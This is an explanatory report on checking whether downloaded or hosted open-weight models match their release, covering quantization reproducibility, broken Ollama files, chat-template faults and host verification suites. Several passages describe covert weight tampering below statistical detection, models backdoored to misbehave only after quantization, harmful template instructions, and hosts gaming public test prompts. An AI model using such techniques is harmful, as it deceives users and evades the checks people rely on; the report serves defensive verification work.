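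The last step failed for the Qwen model. Liu and Tsai quantized the 16-bit file on two kinds of computer, with two builds of the software on each. They got three different results, and none matched the published 4-bit file.

### Why a quantization is hard to repeat

GGUF's common 4-bit formats store weights in small blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight becomes a small whole number. Multiplying that number by the scale gives roughly the original weight (some formats also add an offset). With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.23 becomes 2, and the program reads it back as 0.2. The quantizer tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit of a calculation can change which one the quantizer keeps, and this affects every weight in the block.

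Such differences arise because some processors calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. When Liu and Tsai quantized the same 16-bit file on an Apple computer and a Linux PC, the results differed in three of the four formats they tried. When they turned off the combined operation, the results were identical in all four. This had no measurable effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the change and 10.744 without it. However, llama.cpp had not made the change its default by September 2026.

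Publishers also leave out information that a checker needs. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories whose publisher had been unusually open, providing the 16-bit weights and naming the software release. They reproduced only one file using the information on the repository pages. They then matched the rounding behaviour and copied each tensor's number format from the published file, because a label such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully determine the formats. This reproduced seven of the eight files on an ordinary PC. The last file came from an older software release that adapts to the machine it is built on, and none of the six setups they tried reproduced it.

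Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the Hub and found none that recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its rounding settings. Only 19 named the llama.cpp release. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198, so most of the files may be reproducible in principle. But a checker who rebuilds a file and gets a different hash can't tell whether someone tampered with the original or built it with a different compiler.

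Many quantizers decide which weights to round most carefully by using an importance matrix, a set of statistics from running the model on calibration text. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute one publisher's matrix from the same text. None of its 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 1 part in 18,000. Quantizing the model with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to be able to reproduce the quantized model therefore has to publish the matrix itself.

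Only an exact match with the expected file rules out tampering during quantization, though a close match can make an innocent explanation more plausible. For the Qwen model, the published 4-bit file differed from Liu and Tsai's version by about as much as untampered copies from different machines differ from each other. But an attacker can hide changes within that margin. Liu and Tsai altered the row of numbers that represents a single token, keeping every change too small for their statistical tests to flag, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A second attempt, on a factual question, also worked, while a third failed.

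Having the quantizer sign the file doesn't solve this, because a dishonest quantizer can sign a doctored file too. Even an exact match doesn't show that safety tests of the original model apply to the quantized one. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave once someone quantizes them, and anyone who honestly repeats the quantization will get the same harmful file.

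### Exact copies that do not work

*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) shows that a file can pass every test of origin and still be useless. The study tested ready-made files from the library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. It included all 305 files, from 15 model families, that met its criteria, chiefly that the model could write code and the file was no larger than 8 GB. Patodiya first tested each file on 15 short programming tasks, then used a full set of 164 to test those that did very badly even though less compressed versions of the same model did well.

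Seven of the 305 files failed almost completely. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. All seven were models with at most four billion weights, heavily quantized to roughly 2 or 3 bits per weight. When asked to write a function that returns the length of a text, one produced unrelated words and then repeated "program" until it reached the length limit.

To check whether the files had been corrupted during upload, Patodiya requantized the developers' original weights for five of the seven models, without an importance matrix because the files' data indicated that none had been used. All five matched the library's files tensor for tensor, which showed that distribution had not altered the files and that the quantization itself had ruined the models.

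An importance matrix restored much of the lost performance. With one, the 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved between 106 and 113 tasks, depending on the sample text, up from 0. The library's 4-bit version solved 132. Yet the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still worked without a matrix. Knowing exactly how someone made a file is therefore not enough to predict whether it works, so someone has to run it.

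The first version of the study concluded the opposite, that Ollama's conversions were defective. It had compared the failing files with another distributor's working ones, which were made with an importance matrix. The tensor comparison was also wrong at first because it hashed the tensors in file order, which differed between Ollama's files and Patodiya's. Every pair therefore seemed to differ until the comparison ignored order.

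The count of seven is probably too low because it leaves out DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, whose versions all did badly, including the unquantized one. That version solved 16 of the 164 tasks, or about 10%, whereas its developers report 65.2% on an easier form of the test with their own prompt. The files lack a setting that tells the program how to split text into tokens, but some other models' files lack it too and work well, so Patodiya leaves the cause open. The study tested only programming, so a file that passed may still do poorly at other tasks.

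Ollama was still serving the five rebuilt files unchanged in October 2026, two months after the first test. A user who checked the files' hashes would have found nothing wrong. The 15-task test would have flagged all five, and it takes about half a minute per file on a consumer graphics card.

### Templates, settings and names

A developer may correct a chat template months after release. If the template is in a separate file, the hashes of the weight files stay the same. Pinning the commit or checking a signed manifest covers the template as well. A GGUF file stores the template with the weights, so a hash of the whole file covers it but a comparison of tensors does not. Checking only the weights would miss the attacks Liu and Tsai point to, which put harmful instructions in the template and leave the weights unchanged.

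A missing template can greatly reduce the number of tasks a model solves. Patodiya tested two community files of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B that had no template, so Ollama used a generic format. They solved 16 and 18 of 164 tasks. With the model's own format, the same files solved 98 and 101.

The same name can later point to different files. A repository's name begins with the name of its owner's account. If the owner deletes the account and the hub lets someone else register the name, every script that still uses the old address will download the new owner's files. Pinning to a commit protects against this, because the new repository doesn't contain the old commit and the download fails. A file can also change without a change of owner. Patodiya found that one Ollama file had been replaced between the first test and a later one.

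Uploads with different names can also contain the same weights. One of the five broken files, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5, was also on the Hugging Face Hub as byte-for-byte identical copies under two unrelated names. A third upload had the same tensors but a different file hash. Comparing these uploads with each other would not have provided an independent check of the weights.

And even when the files, the template and the settings all match, different hardware can produce slightly different output.

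### The missing link to the evaluation

All these methods link a download to a published release. To link it to an evaluation, the developer would also have to publish the hash of the checkpoint it tested, next to the results. Readers could then check whether the released model was the same one. They would still have to trust the developer's claim that the scores came from that checkpoint, but for an open-weight model they could rerun the tests.

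CoSAI distinguishes a signed statement of a model's hash from statements about how the developer made the model and about its properties, such as its score on a benchmark. The signing standards would allow a developer to link the weights to their evaluation by signing a statement that gives both the hash and the score. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them, so its signature doesn't cover anything that happened earlier. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could alter the weights in between. If tuning continues during the safety tests, as it did with OpenAI's o1, the developer would need to record a hash for each checkpoint it tests.

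Outside evaluators can't always compute the hash themselves. If UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on someone else's servers, they had no files to hash and could only have asked the host or Moonshot for the value.

European rules come close to requiring such a record. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has a "Model authenticity" field for "Evidence that establishes the provenance and authenticity of the model". The examples given are "a secure hash if binaries are distributed" and, for a service, "the URL endpoint". Developers have to fill in the field only "where available". For a closed model, a URL identifies where users send their requests but not which weights process them.

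The public doesn't normally see the answer. It goes to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models, and to national authorities, but only on request. Companies that build products on the model don't receive it. The form also has no field for evaluation results, so even an official who obtained the hash would need other documents to find out whether the developer had tested that version.

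The form is part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers who sign the code promise to update the documentation when they release a new version of a model, and to keep the old documentation until ten years after the model first went on the market. These promises don't apply to models under a free and open-source licence that meet the Act's conditions, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The exemption covers many of the models whose hashes the public could check. The code is also voluntary, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI as signatories, but not Meta, Moonshot AI or DeepSeek.

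California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. However, the law does not require a hash, and a developer that considers an update minor can release it without a new report.

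## Do third-party hosts serve open models as released?

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and by the middle of the month at least eleven hosts were selling access to it. Artificial Analysis ran the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest of 30 problems, 32 times on each endpoint, with the model's reasoning effort set to "high". Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, republished the results and a second set from 20 August.

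| Host | Median score, first results | Median score, 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not on the chart |
| Google Vertex | Not on the chart | 83.3% |

Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a typical run solved 28 problems on the best endpoints and 11 on the worst.

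CompactifAI, which scored lowest, openly sells compressed models. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft said Azure scored low because it had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium effort. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure's score rose to 93.3%. Groq's score also rose, but Willison doesn't give a reason. Amazon's low score was still unexplained.

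This test could catch only some faults. AIME problems are short and require no tools, so an endpoint could have scored 93.3% while garbling every tool call or cutting off long documents.

### A broader test with a reference copy

In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares each endpoint with a reference deployment. The company runs this deployment itself, using the official weights and the developer's recommended settings and number format, and publishes its commands so that others can repeat the set-up. For the first three models, it used SGLang on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

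Artificial Analysis runs the same three tests on the endpoint and the reference copy, as described in its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*. The first has 500 tool-calling tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and the model attempts each task three times. The second has 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and the third has 25 questions about document sets of around 100,000 tokens. The model answers each of these questions ten times. The selection of items for all three tests favours harder ones.

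The index expresses each score as a share of the reference copy's score and averages the three:

$$\text{Index} = \frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{\text{tools}_{\text{endpoint}}}{\text{tools}_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{\text{reasoning}_{\text{endpoint}}}{\text{reasoning}_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{\text{long context}_{\text{endpoint}}}{\text{long context}_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

An endpoint that matches the reference on everything scores 100% overall, but averaging can hide a serious fault in one area. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, against 37% for the reference copy, a loss of about two fifths of the successful calls. An endpoint with only that fault would still score 86% overall. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* omits endpoints that score below 90% from a chart of hosts' cost and speed. An endpoint that lost 30% of its tool-calling score and nothing else would just qualify for the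 chart.

Because answers vary from run to run, Artificial Analysis also computes a 95% confidence interval for each index score, which reflects the variation between repeats on both the endpoint and the reference copy. If the interval includes 100%, the endpoint counts as at parity. The long-context test is the least precise of the three because it yields only 250 answers per endpoint, compared with 1,500 for tool calling and 2,500 for reasoning. Version 1.1, launched on 9 November 2026, narrowed the long-context intervals.

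Under this rule, about one faithful endpoint in twenty will fall outside the range by chance. An endpoint at parity can still differ from the reference, either by too little for the test to detect or on tasks the test doesn't include. Parity is therefore evidence that the benchmark scores match, but not that the output distributions are identical. A 2024 audit of 31 Llama endpoints tested the distribution more directly, by comparing samples of text.

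### Where hosts stood in late 2026

Artificial Analysis publishes the results on a separate page for each model. The most recent model with a full set of scores is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The table combines *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* with the corresponding pages for gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model and date of the results page | Endpoints with a score | Endpoints at 95% or more | Lowest and highest |
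|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, November | 25 | 22 | 67% and 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b, November | 15 | 10 | 78% and 104% |
| Kimi K3, October | 10 | 9 | 93% and 102% |
| GLM-5.2, October | 11 | 8 | 73% and 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August | 9 | 9 | 97% and 107% |

Of the 70 endpoints, 58 reached at least 95% of the reference score, and seven fell below 85%. Most hosts therefore serve these models at roughly the accuracy of the released files, but a customer who picks a host at random has about a one in ten chance of getting a much less accurate copy.

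The host alone doesn't reliably predict which endpoints are bad. DeepInfra scored 73% on GLM-5.2 but between 96% and 98% on GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. Scaleway scored 75% on GLM-5.2 and 98% on gpt-oss-120b. Together AI had one of the weakest gpt-oss-120b endpoints, at 81%, but matched the reference on Kimi K3. This suggests that the problem is usually how a host set up a particular model, not a policy it applies to all its models.

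Past results are not a much better guide. On the 2025 AIME test, Together AI shared first place for gpt-oss-120b and Amazon came near the bottom. In November 2026, Amazon had the highest index score for the same model, at 104%. Together AI's service did not necessarily get worse, because the index covers tool calling and long documents, which AIME does not test.

The reference copy isn't perfect either. Six of the nine DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints scored above 100%, meaning they beat it, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored highest, at 107%. One possible reason is that the reference runs scored slightly low by chance, which would make all nine percentages too high because they all depend on those runs. Another is that DeepSeek runs its model slightly better than its public instructions describe. In that case, an endpoint could match the reference copy and still perform worse than DeepSeek's own.

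The results also apply only to the time of testing, and a host can change its software the next day. The index drops a model when a newer version replaces it, even if hosts still sell the old one. By November, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* no longer gave accuracy scores for the April release, although it still listed seven hosts.

### How the right weights give worse answers

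People suspect lower precision first. It slightly shifts every probability the model computes, and a reasoning model generates tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, so a single wrong step can lead to a wrong answer.

Even so, a 4-bit label does not predict a low score. Of the three GLM-5.2 endpoints that Artificial Analysis lists with both a 4-bit format and a score, Nebius scored 100%, Parasail 98% and DeepInfra 73%. Both of Supernova's 4-bit endpoints for GLM-5.3 scored 99%. DeepInfra may have quantized GLM-5.2 badly, or the loss may have come from something else, such as a limit on the length of replies. For gpt-oss-120b, a 4-bit format is consistent with the release. According to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-120b*, OpenAI trained the model with its expert layers, which hold most of the weights, in a 4-bit format.

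The KV cache is harder to judge from the index because Artificial Analysis' own reference copies of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro store it in 8 bits. If an 8-bit cache does any harm, it affects the reference copies too, and an endpoint with the same defect will look normal.

Limits on output length do more visible damage. A reasoning model's reasoning tokens count towards the limit. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GLM-5.2 wrote an average of 43,000 tokens per task, 37,000 of them reasoning, on Artificial Analysis's general test of intelligence. A host that stopped every reply at 32,000 tokens, for example, would cut off many before the answer, and each of those would count as wrong. On the hard reasoning questions, the GLM-5.2 endpoints with the tightest limits scored at most half as much as the reference copy.

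The context window limits the combined length of the prompt and reply, so it matters for long documents. Hosts of gpt-oss-120b advertise windows of 128,000 to 131,000 tokens. A 100,000-token prompt leaves about 30,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer, so even a slightly smaller window can cut the task short. For models with larger windows, the test is less likely to detect that a host has reduced the window. CoreWeave and Together AI offered GLM-5.2 with a window of 262,000 tokens, while most other hosts offered about a million. Both scored 97% because the test documents fit, but neither could have processed a 500,000-token document.

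Hosts can also apply the wrong reasoning effort without any error message. gpt-oss-120b has low, medium and high settings, and the host's software must pass the customer's choice to the model. Azure was using an old version of vLLM that did not. A year later, Artificial Analysis was still finding gpt-oss-120b endpoints that produced far fewer reasoning tokens than the reference copy at the same setting.

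Counting tokens is an easy way to narrow down the cause. The lowest-scoring endpoints wrote about half as many tokens as the reference copy, so a length limit or reduced effort is more likely than rounding. The first two are easy to tell apart because a reply that hits a limit stops abruptly, often in the middle of its reasoning, while a reply written at lower effort is shorter but complete.

Tool calling depends on more of the host's software than ordinary chat does. The customer's application sends a list of the tools it can run, such as a web search, and the chat template writes this list into the prompt. To call a tool, the model writes a request as text in a format it learned in training. A program called a parser then finds the request and converts it into data the application can use. If the parser is missing or is built for another format, the application receives stray text and does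 nothing. Hosts can easily miss this step, because anyone serving gpt-oss-120b with vLLM has to switch on the right parser explicitly, as Qualcomm's *vLLM Supports Tool Call Parsing* explains.

### Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one such failure in detail. An engineer downloaded the official weights of Kimi K2, ran them with vLLM and sent about 4,000 requests from a test that Moonshot publishes for hosts. The model had made 1,286 tool calls through Moonshot's own API, all valid. The engineer's copy made 248, of which 218 were valid.

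To find the fault, the engineer applied the chat template by hand and sent the finished text to a simpler vLLM interface that does no formatting. Most of the failures disappeared, so the weights were fine and the problem was in how vLLM used the template.

Moonshot's template has an option that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's formatting function names explicitly. Moonshot's function accepted this option through a catch-all for extra options, so vLLM silently dropped it. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.

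A second fault appeared in conversations that already contained tool calls, where the text of the assistant's earlier message was sometimes empty. vLLM converted the empty text into a list containing one empty item. The template was written for plain text, so it printed the list, including its brackets, into the prompt.

The last fault was in vLLM's parser. Kimi K2 is supposed to label each tool call with the word "functions", a dot, the tool's name and a number, as in "functions.search:2". If earlier messages contained labels in another style, the model sometimes copied that style and wrote "search:2". Because this label had no dot, the parser discarded a call that was otherwise correct. Moonshot's API prevents this by rewriting the old labels before passing them to the model.

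After Moonshot corrected its template and configuration files, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000, which was still only about three quarters of the calls the model attempted. (The account gives 1,007 in a table and 971 in the text.) Some of the invalid calls were to tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available for the current request. Moonshot's API has a component called the Enforcer that stops the model from writing the name of an unavailable tool, but vLLM had no equivalent.

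A hash of the weight files would have matched both before and after the repair. Pinning the version would have made matters worse, because a host that stayed on the original commit would have kept the faulty template. The case also makes "as released" harder to define. Moonshot's API adds label rewriting and the Enforcer to the published model, so a host can run the download exactly as published and still do worse than Moonshot. If a developer measures tool calling through an API like this, the scores are for a system that nobody else can download.

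### Compression, cost-cutting and mistakes

A host that serves a weaker copy of a model may have told its customers, may be hiding it to save money, or may not know. Customers would respond very differently to each case, but the model's test score can be the same in all three.

Compression is easiest to recognise when the host discloses it. Several GLM-5.2 hosts state in the endpoint's name that they use a 4-bit or 8-bit format. This shows how the host stores the numbers but not how much accuracy the model has lost. CompactifAI promised in a press release that its "highly-compressed versions" of leading models would "retain original accuracy". Its score of 36.7%, when other hosts reached 93.3%, is hard to reconcile with that promise. Multiverse Computing, the company behind CompactifAI, later did much better. In November 2026 it had the cheapest GLM-5.3 endpoint, which scored 96%. The listing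 gives no number format, so customers can't tell from it whether the model was compressed.

Quantization is the obvious way for a host to secretly cut costs. Cutting the reasoning short is less obviously profitable, since hosts usually charge by the token, although it does free machines for other customers. Neither Willison nor Artificial Analysis identifies a host that secretly degraded a model to save money.

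Prices offer some indirect evidence about whether hosts sacrifice accuracy to undercut their rivals. If they did, the cheapest endpoints should tend to be the worst. For GLM-5.3, the cheapest endpoint cost 45 cents per task and scored 96%, while the most expensive cost almost 35 dollars and had the lowest score, 67%. For GLM-5.2, the two low scores came from the cheapest and the most expensive of the scored hosts. Undercutting can't explain a bad copy at the highest price, but a mistake could, as could a host quietly widening its profit margin.

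Azure's 80% score doesn't show whether Microsoft ran every request at medium effort by mistake or to save computing power. The later rise to 93.3% fits Microsoft's explanation that its software was at fault, but a company caught cutting costs could also have restored the quality and blamed the software. Requests at the low setting would have provided better evidence. If the old software ran every request at medium, as Microsoft says, customers who asked for low effort would have received more reasoning than they wanted, at Microsoft's expense. A company trying to save money would have had no reason to do that. Anyone could have run this check, but only while the fault lasted.

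Developers can make some of these mistakes likely by the way they release models. Willison complains that they tend to release open models as a set of weights with loose instructions for running them on one platform, and leave most quantization and conversion to others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* collection of guides warned that getting the models to perform as expected "might take some time". A user reported in *Errors in chat template compared to spec* that the template in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b repository differed from OpenAI's published description of the format, mostly in how it handled tools, which would mean that a host could not follow both.

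Some hosts have also fixed problems in a release for all users. Fireworks AI says it found and fixed a critical bug in how gpt-oss split text into tokens, then contributed the fix to the shared code. It also says that some results with its fixes were higher than those OpenAI had reported. Fireworks was advertising its own service, but the claim is plausible because DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints later outscored Artificial Analysis' reference copy.

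Artificial Analysis repeats its tests when a host asks, so a host that corrects a fault can get a new score quickly. The host then also knows roughly when the test will come. If several runs fall on the same date, Artificial Analysis uses the one with the fewest failed tasks. Both practices are fair to hosts that have fixed an honest mistake, but they make the published score a better guide to what an endpoint can do than to what customers usually get.

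## How do developers' verification suites check a host?

Users who get bad answers from a hosted copy of an open-weight model often blame the model, so its developer has a reason to check hosts. Moonshot AI began checking them in 2025 with K2 Vendor Verifier, a free test that compares a host's tool calling with its own API's. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check.

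The complaints soon went beyond tool calling. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, users often reported odd benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a large share of these to wrong sampling settings. In response, Moonshot made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons. (A top-p of 0.95 restricts the choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.) The API also began to check that customers correctly send back the model's earlier reasoning.

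Settings did not explain all the differences in results. On one public benchmark, the official API and a third-party API gave very different results, and Moonshot found similar gaps at many other hosts. In April 2026, it released a broader suite, Kimi Vendor Verifier, together with the model Kimi K2.6.

### The six parts of Kimi Vendor Verifier

| Part | What the endpoint has to do | Fault it should expose | Official API's score |
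|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter checks | Enforce the limits on temperature, top-p and other settings | Wrong sampling settings | Must pass all |
| OCRBench | Read text in images | A broken image pipeline | 91.0% |
| MMMU Pro | Answer university-level questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Solve 30 contest problems, 32 times each | KV cache bugs and damage from quantization | 98.4% |
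| Tool calling | Call tools at the right moments and in the right format | Faulty templates and parsers | Published request by request |
| SWE-Bench | Fix bugs in real software projects | Faults that build up over a long task | Not published |

An endpoint must pass all the parameter checks before the benchmarks begin. Otherwise, a wrong temperature could lower every later score and look like damage from quantization. OCRBench comes next because it takes only five minutes. Replies to the AIME problems can run up to 98,304 tokens, long enough for a small cache fault to show.

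Kimi's announcement gives the official scores without margins of error, so a checker has to work out how large a gap matters. The AIME part produces 960 answers. At 98.4% accuracy, each score has a standard error of at most 0.4 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of at most 0.6 points. An endpoint that scores 98% could easily be as good as the official API, while one that scores 97% probably isn't.

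Moonshot took about 15 hours to run the whole suite on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each. A customer who tests somebody else's endpoint needs no servers but has to pay for the tokens. The AIME part alone would use 94 million tokens if every reply reached the limit.

Outsiders can run only five of the six parts. Moonshot has not released the SWE-Bench part because it depends on a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run code. This leaves a gap, since no other part tests a complete programming task. Moonshot says it is looking for lighter tests of this kind.

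### How the suite scores tool calling

For each test request, a model with access to tools either calls one or replies in ordinary text. The suite compares the host's decision with the one that the official API made on the same request. Suppose the official API calls a tool in 50 of 100 requests and the host in 48, with 40 requests in common. Precision is the share of the host's calls that match an official one, and recall is the share of the official calls that the host also makes. F1 combines them:

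$$\text{precision}=\frac{40}{48}=0.83 \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{40}{50}=0.80 \qquad F_1=\frac{2\times 40}{48+50}=0.82$$

The host made 8 calls that the official API did not and missed 10 that the API made, so the two disagreed on 18 requests.

F1 measures only the decision to call a tool, so the suite also reports schema accuracy, the share of calls with a valid format. Each request includes a schema that describes the data each tool accepts. For example, one search tool in the test set requires a list of queries, so a call that sends a single piece of text is invalid even if searching was the right decision.

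The repair of Kimi K2 on vLLM shows why a checker needs both schema accuracy and F1. Schema accuracy fell from 88% before the repair to 76% afterwards, so a checker using it alone would have ranked the broken copy above the repaired one. Ranking by F1 gives the correct order, because vLLM reports 0.84 for the repaired copy, while the broken copy made so few tool calls that it could not have scored above 0.32 even if every call had matched an official one.

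The pass mark for F1 is loose. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test for a general evaluation toolkit, puts it at roughly 0.73. Even a faithful copy can't be expected to score perfectly, because at a temperature of 1.0 the same model may call a tool on one attempt and not on the next. But if a host makes about as many calls as the official API and scores exactly 0.73, the two disagree about whether to call a tool on more than a quarter of all requests. A host that called a tool on every request would still score 0.66. Sending each request to both endpoints several times would show how often each one calls a tool on that request, and would justify a stricter mark.

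### Results for Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* includes results from 15 November 2025. The full test had about 4,000 requests.

| Endpoint or serving program | Tool calls made | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 1,958 | 100% |
| Moonshot AI Turbo | 1,984 | 1,984 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 1,703 | 100% |
| InfiniAI | 1,827 | 1,825 | 99.9% |
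| SiliconFlow | 2,119 | 2,097 | 99.0% |
| GMICloud | 1,850 | 1,775 | 95.9% |
| AtlasCloud | 1,878 | 1,798 | 95.7% |
| SGLang | 1,874 | 1,790 | 95.5% |
| vLLM | 2,128 | 1,856 | 87.2% |
| Parasail | 2,108 | 1,837 | 87.1% |

Fireworks had perfect schema accuracy, so its customers would have seen no malformed tool calls. But the model it hosted made 13% fewer calls than the one on Moonshot's main endpoint, too large a gap to be chance.

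The SGLang and vLLM rows show roughly what a host gets by running the published model on standard software. Parasail's figures are almost the same as vLLM's, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Parasail was running an ordinary vLLM set-up with its known faults and had not weakened the model to save money.

For the newer suite, Kimi promised a public leaderboard of hosts. Hosts also report their own results. In *The Benchmark Gap*, Fireworks AI reports that its Kimi K2.5 endpoint matched the official API throughout Kimi Vendor Verifier. Fireworks has an interest in reporting a match, but anyone with an account could repeat the public parts of the suite.

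### Checks by MiniMax and OpenAI

MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, uses a smaller test suite. EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* describes a version with 102 prompts, which checks for specific symptoms instead of measuring general ability. It flags replies that contain reasoning but neither an answer nor a tool call, and replies that repeat the same three-word sequence four or more times. Other prompts check whether the host has rearranged the fields in a tool's description. One asks in Japanese about New Year's gifts, and the endpoint fails if Russian letters appear in the reply. According to MiniMax, this kind of language error is sensitive to the sampling settings, so a failure also suggests that those settings may be wrong.

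A correctly configured host should reach 98% on both deciding when to call a tool and formatting the call. MiniMax sends each prompt to every host ten times and averages the results, which reduces the randomness that makes Moonshot's F1 hard to interpret. It uses its own platform as the baseline. In April 2026, that platform scored 95.59% on tool-call accuracy with the model M2.5, and 80% on keeping to the right language. If tool-call accuracy is the same measure as EvalScope's schema accuracy, MiniMax's own platform scored below the 98% expected of hosts.

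OpenAI put a compatibility test in the gpt-oss code repository so that hosts can check details such as their tool-calling templates. The accompanying guide is dated 11 August 2025, six days after the release. The evaluation code that came with the models also includes the AIME problems, and running that test on a small model takes much less computation. Willison reports in *TIL* that he ran it on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models, in about three and a half hours on a MacBook. He used eight attempts per problem and low reasoning effort, so his run tested long replies less heavily than Moonshot's version does.

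### What happens to a host that fails

Customers may not read the bad results a developer publishes, so Moonshot also tries to prevent failures. It works with the developers of the serving programs vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers to fix faults at their source, and it gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems before launch.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards customers' requests to competing hosts, can send fewer requests to a host that performs poorly. In October 2025, *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) set out a plan to test hosts soon after each model's release and show them the results privately. OpenRouter would remove any host that fell outside an acceptable range and restore it once the problem was fixed.

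The system that OpenRouter made the default in March 2026 is milder. For requests that include tools, it moves unusually weak hosts to the back of the queue and recalculates the order about every five minutes (Oliva, 2026, *Auto Exacto*). Hosts with too little data stay in the middle. Customers can still choose a demoted host directly, or bypass the system by asking for the cheapest host.

The ranking uses each host's speed, its tool-call errors on customers' real requests, and its scores on two benchmarks. One is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the other is a simulation in which the model handles requests from an airline's customers. Oliva reports that in the first two days or so, the share of GLM-5 and GLM-4.7 requests with tool-call errors fell from about 8% to about 1%. For DeepSeek V3.2, the error rate fell by 16% and the airline score rose from 69% to 74%.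 These are OpenRouter's own figures over a short period, but they suggest that choosing a better host can fix much of the problem without changing the model.

However, OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* defines the error rate to cover only requests in which the model finished by calling a tool, so an endpoint that fails to make calls at all can look healthy. A commenter in Hacker News' *Kimi vendor verifier* discussion alleged that Amazon's copies of Kimi K2 and K2.5 had such a fault, and that 20% to 30% of attempted tool calls silently ended the conversation. The error rate would miss those failures, but the airline benchmark should detect them, because the model can't complete a booking change without its tools.

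OpenRouter also compares hosts with one another, whereas Moonshot compares them with its own API. For each benchmark, OpenRouter takes the median score of all endpoints over roughly the first 21 days of testing and demotes an endpoint that later falls more than two standard deviations below that median. If most hosts run the same faulty version of vLLM, the median will reflect the fault and none of them will stand out. The median is more likely to include faults if testing starts at a model's launch, since Oliva says that hosts differ most then, while they are still fixing their software. A threshold set in those weeks may stay too low after most hosts have improved.

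### Can a host pass and still serve a different model?

Passing one of these suites means that an endpoint behaved enough like the reference on the tested tasks. None of the suites compares weights, and Kimi Vendor Verifier does not test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

The choice of reference also causes problems. A host that runs the published files faithfully can still lose points because it lacks the Enforcer and Moonshot's other additions. A developer's figures can also be too low. Fireworks AI believes OpenAI under-reported gpt-oss's tool-calling scores by 5% to 10%. Since F1 is calculated as if every official decision were correct, a host loses points for disagreeing even where the official API made a mistake.

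Artificial Analysis avoids most of this by building the reference for its Endpoint Accuracy Index from the published files. But the serving program still affects the scores. In Moonshot's November results, SGLang and vLLM differed by eight points in schema accuracy on the same model. A fair comparison would give hosts the scores of both the official API and a named, repeatable set-up, so they could see how much of a gap came from Moonshot's extra software.

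A dishonest host could also learn to recognise the test. The AIME problems and many of the tool-calling prompts are public, so the host could send those to a good copy of the model and everything else to a cheaper one. Moonshot may be able to detect this, because the 2,000 prompts in EvalScope's version are only half of its test set. If the other half is still private, Moonshot can compare a host's results on the two halves. A clearly better result on the public half would suggest that the host was treating those prompts differently. The comparison would become less effective with each use, because the host sees the private prompts whenever Moonshot sends them. OpenRouter's error counts are harder to manipulate because they come from customers' ordinary requests.

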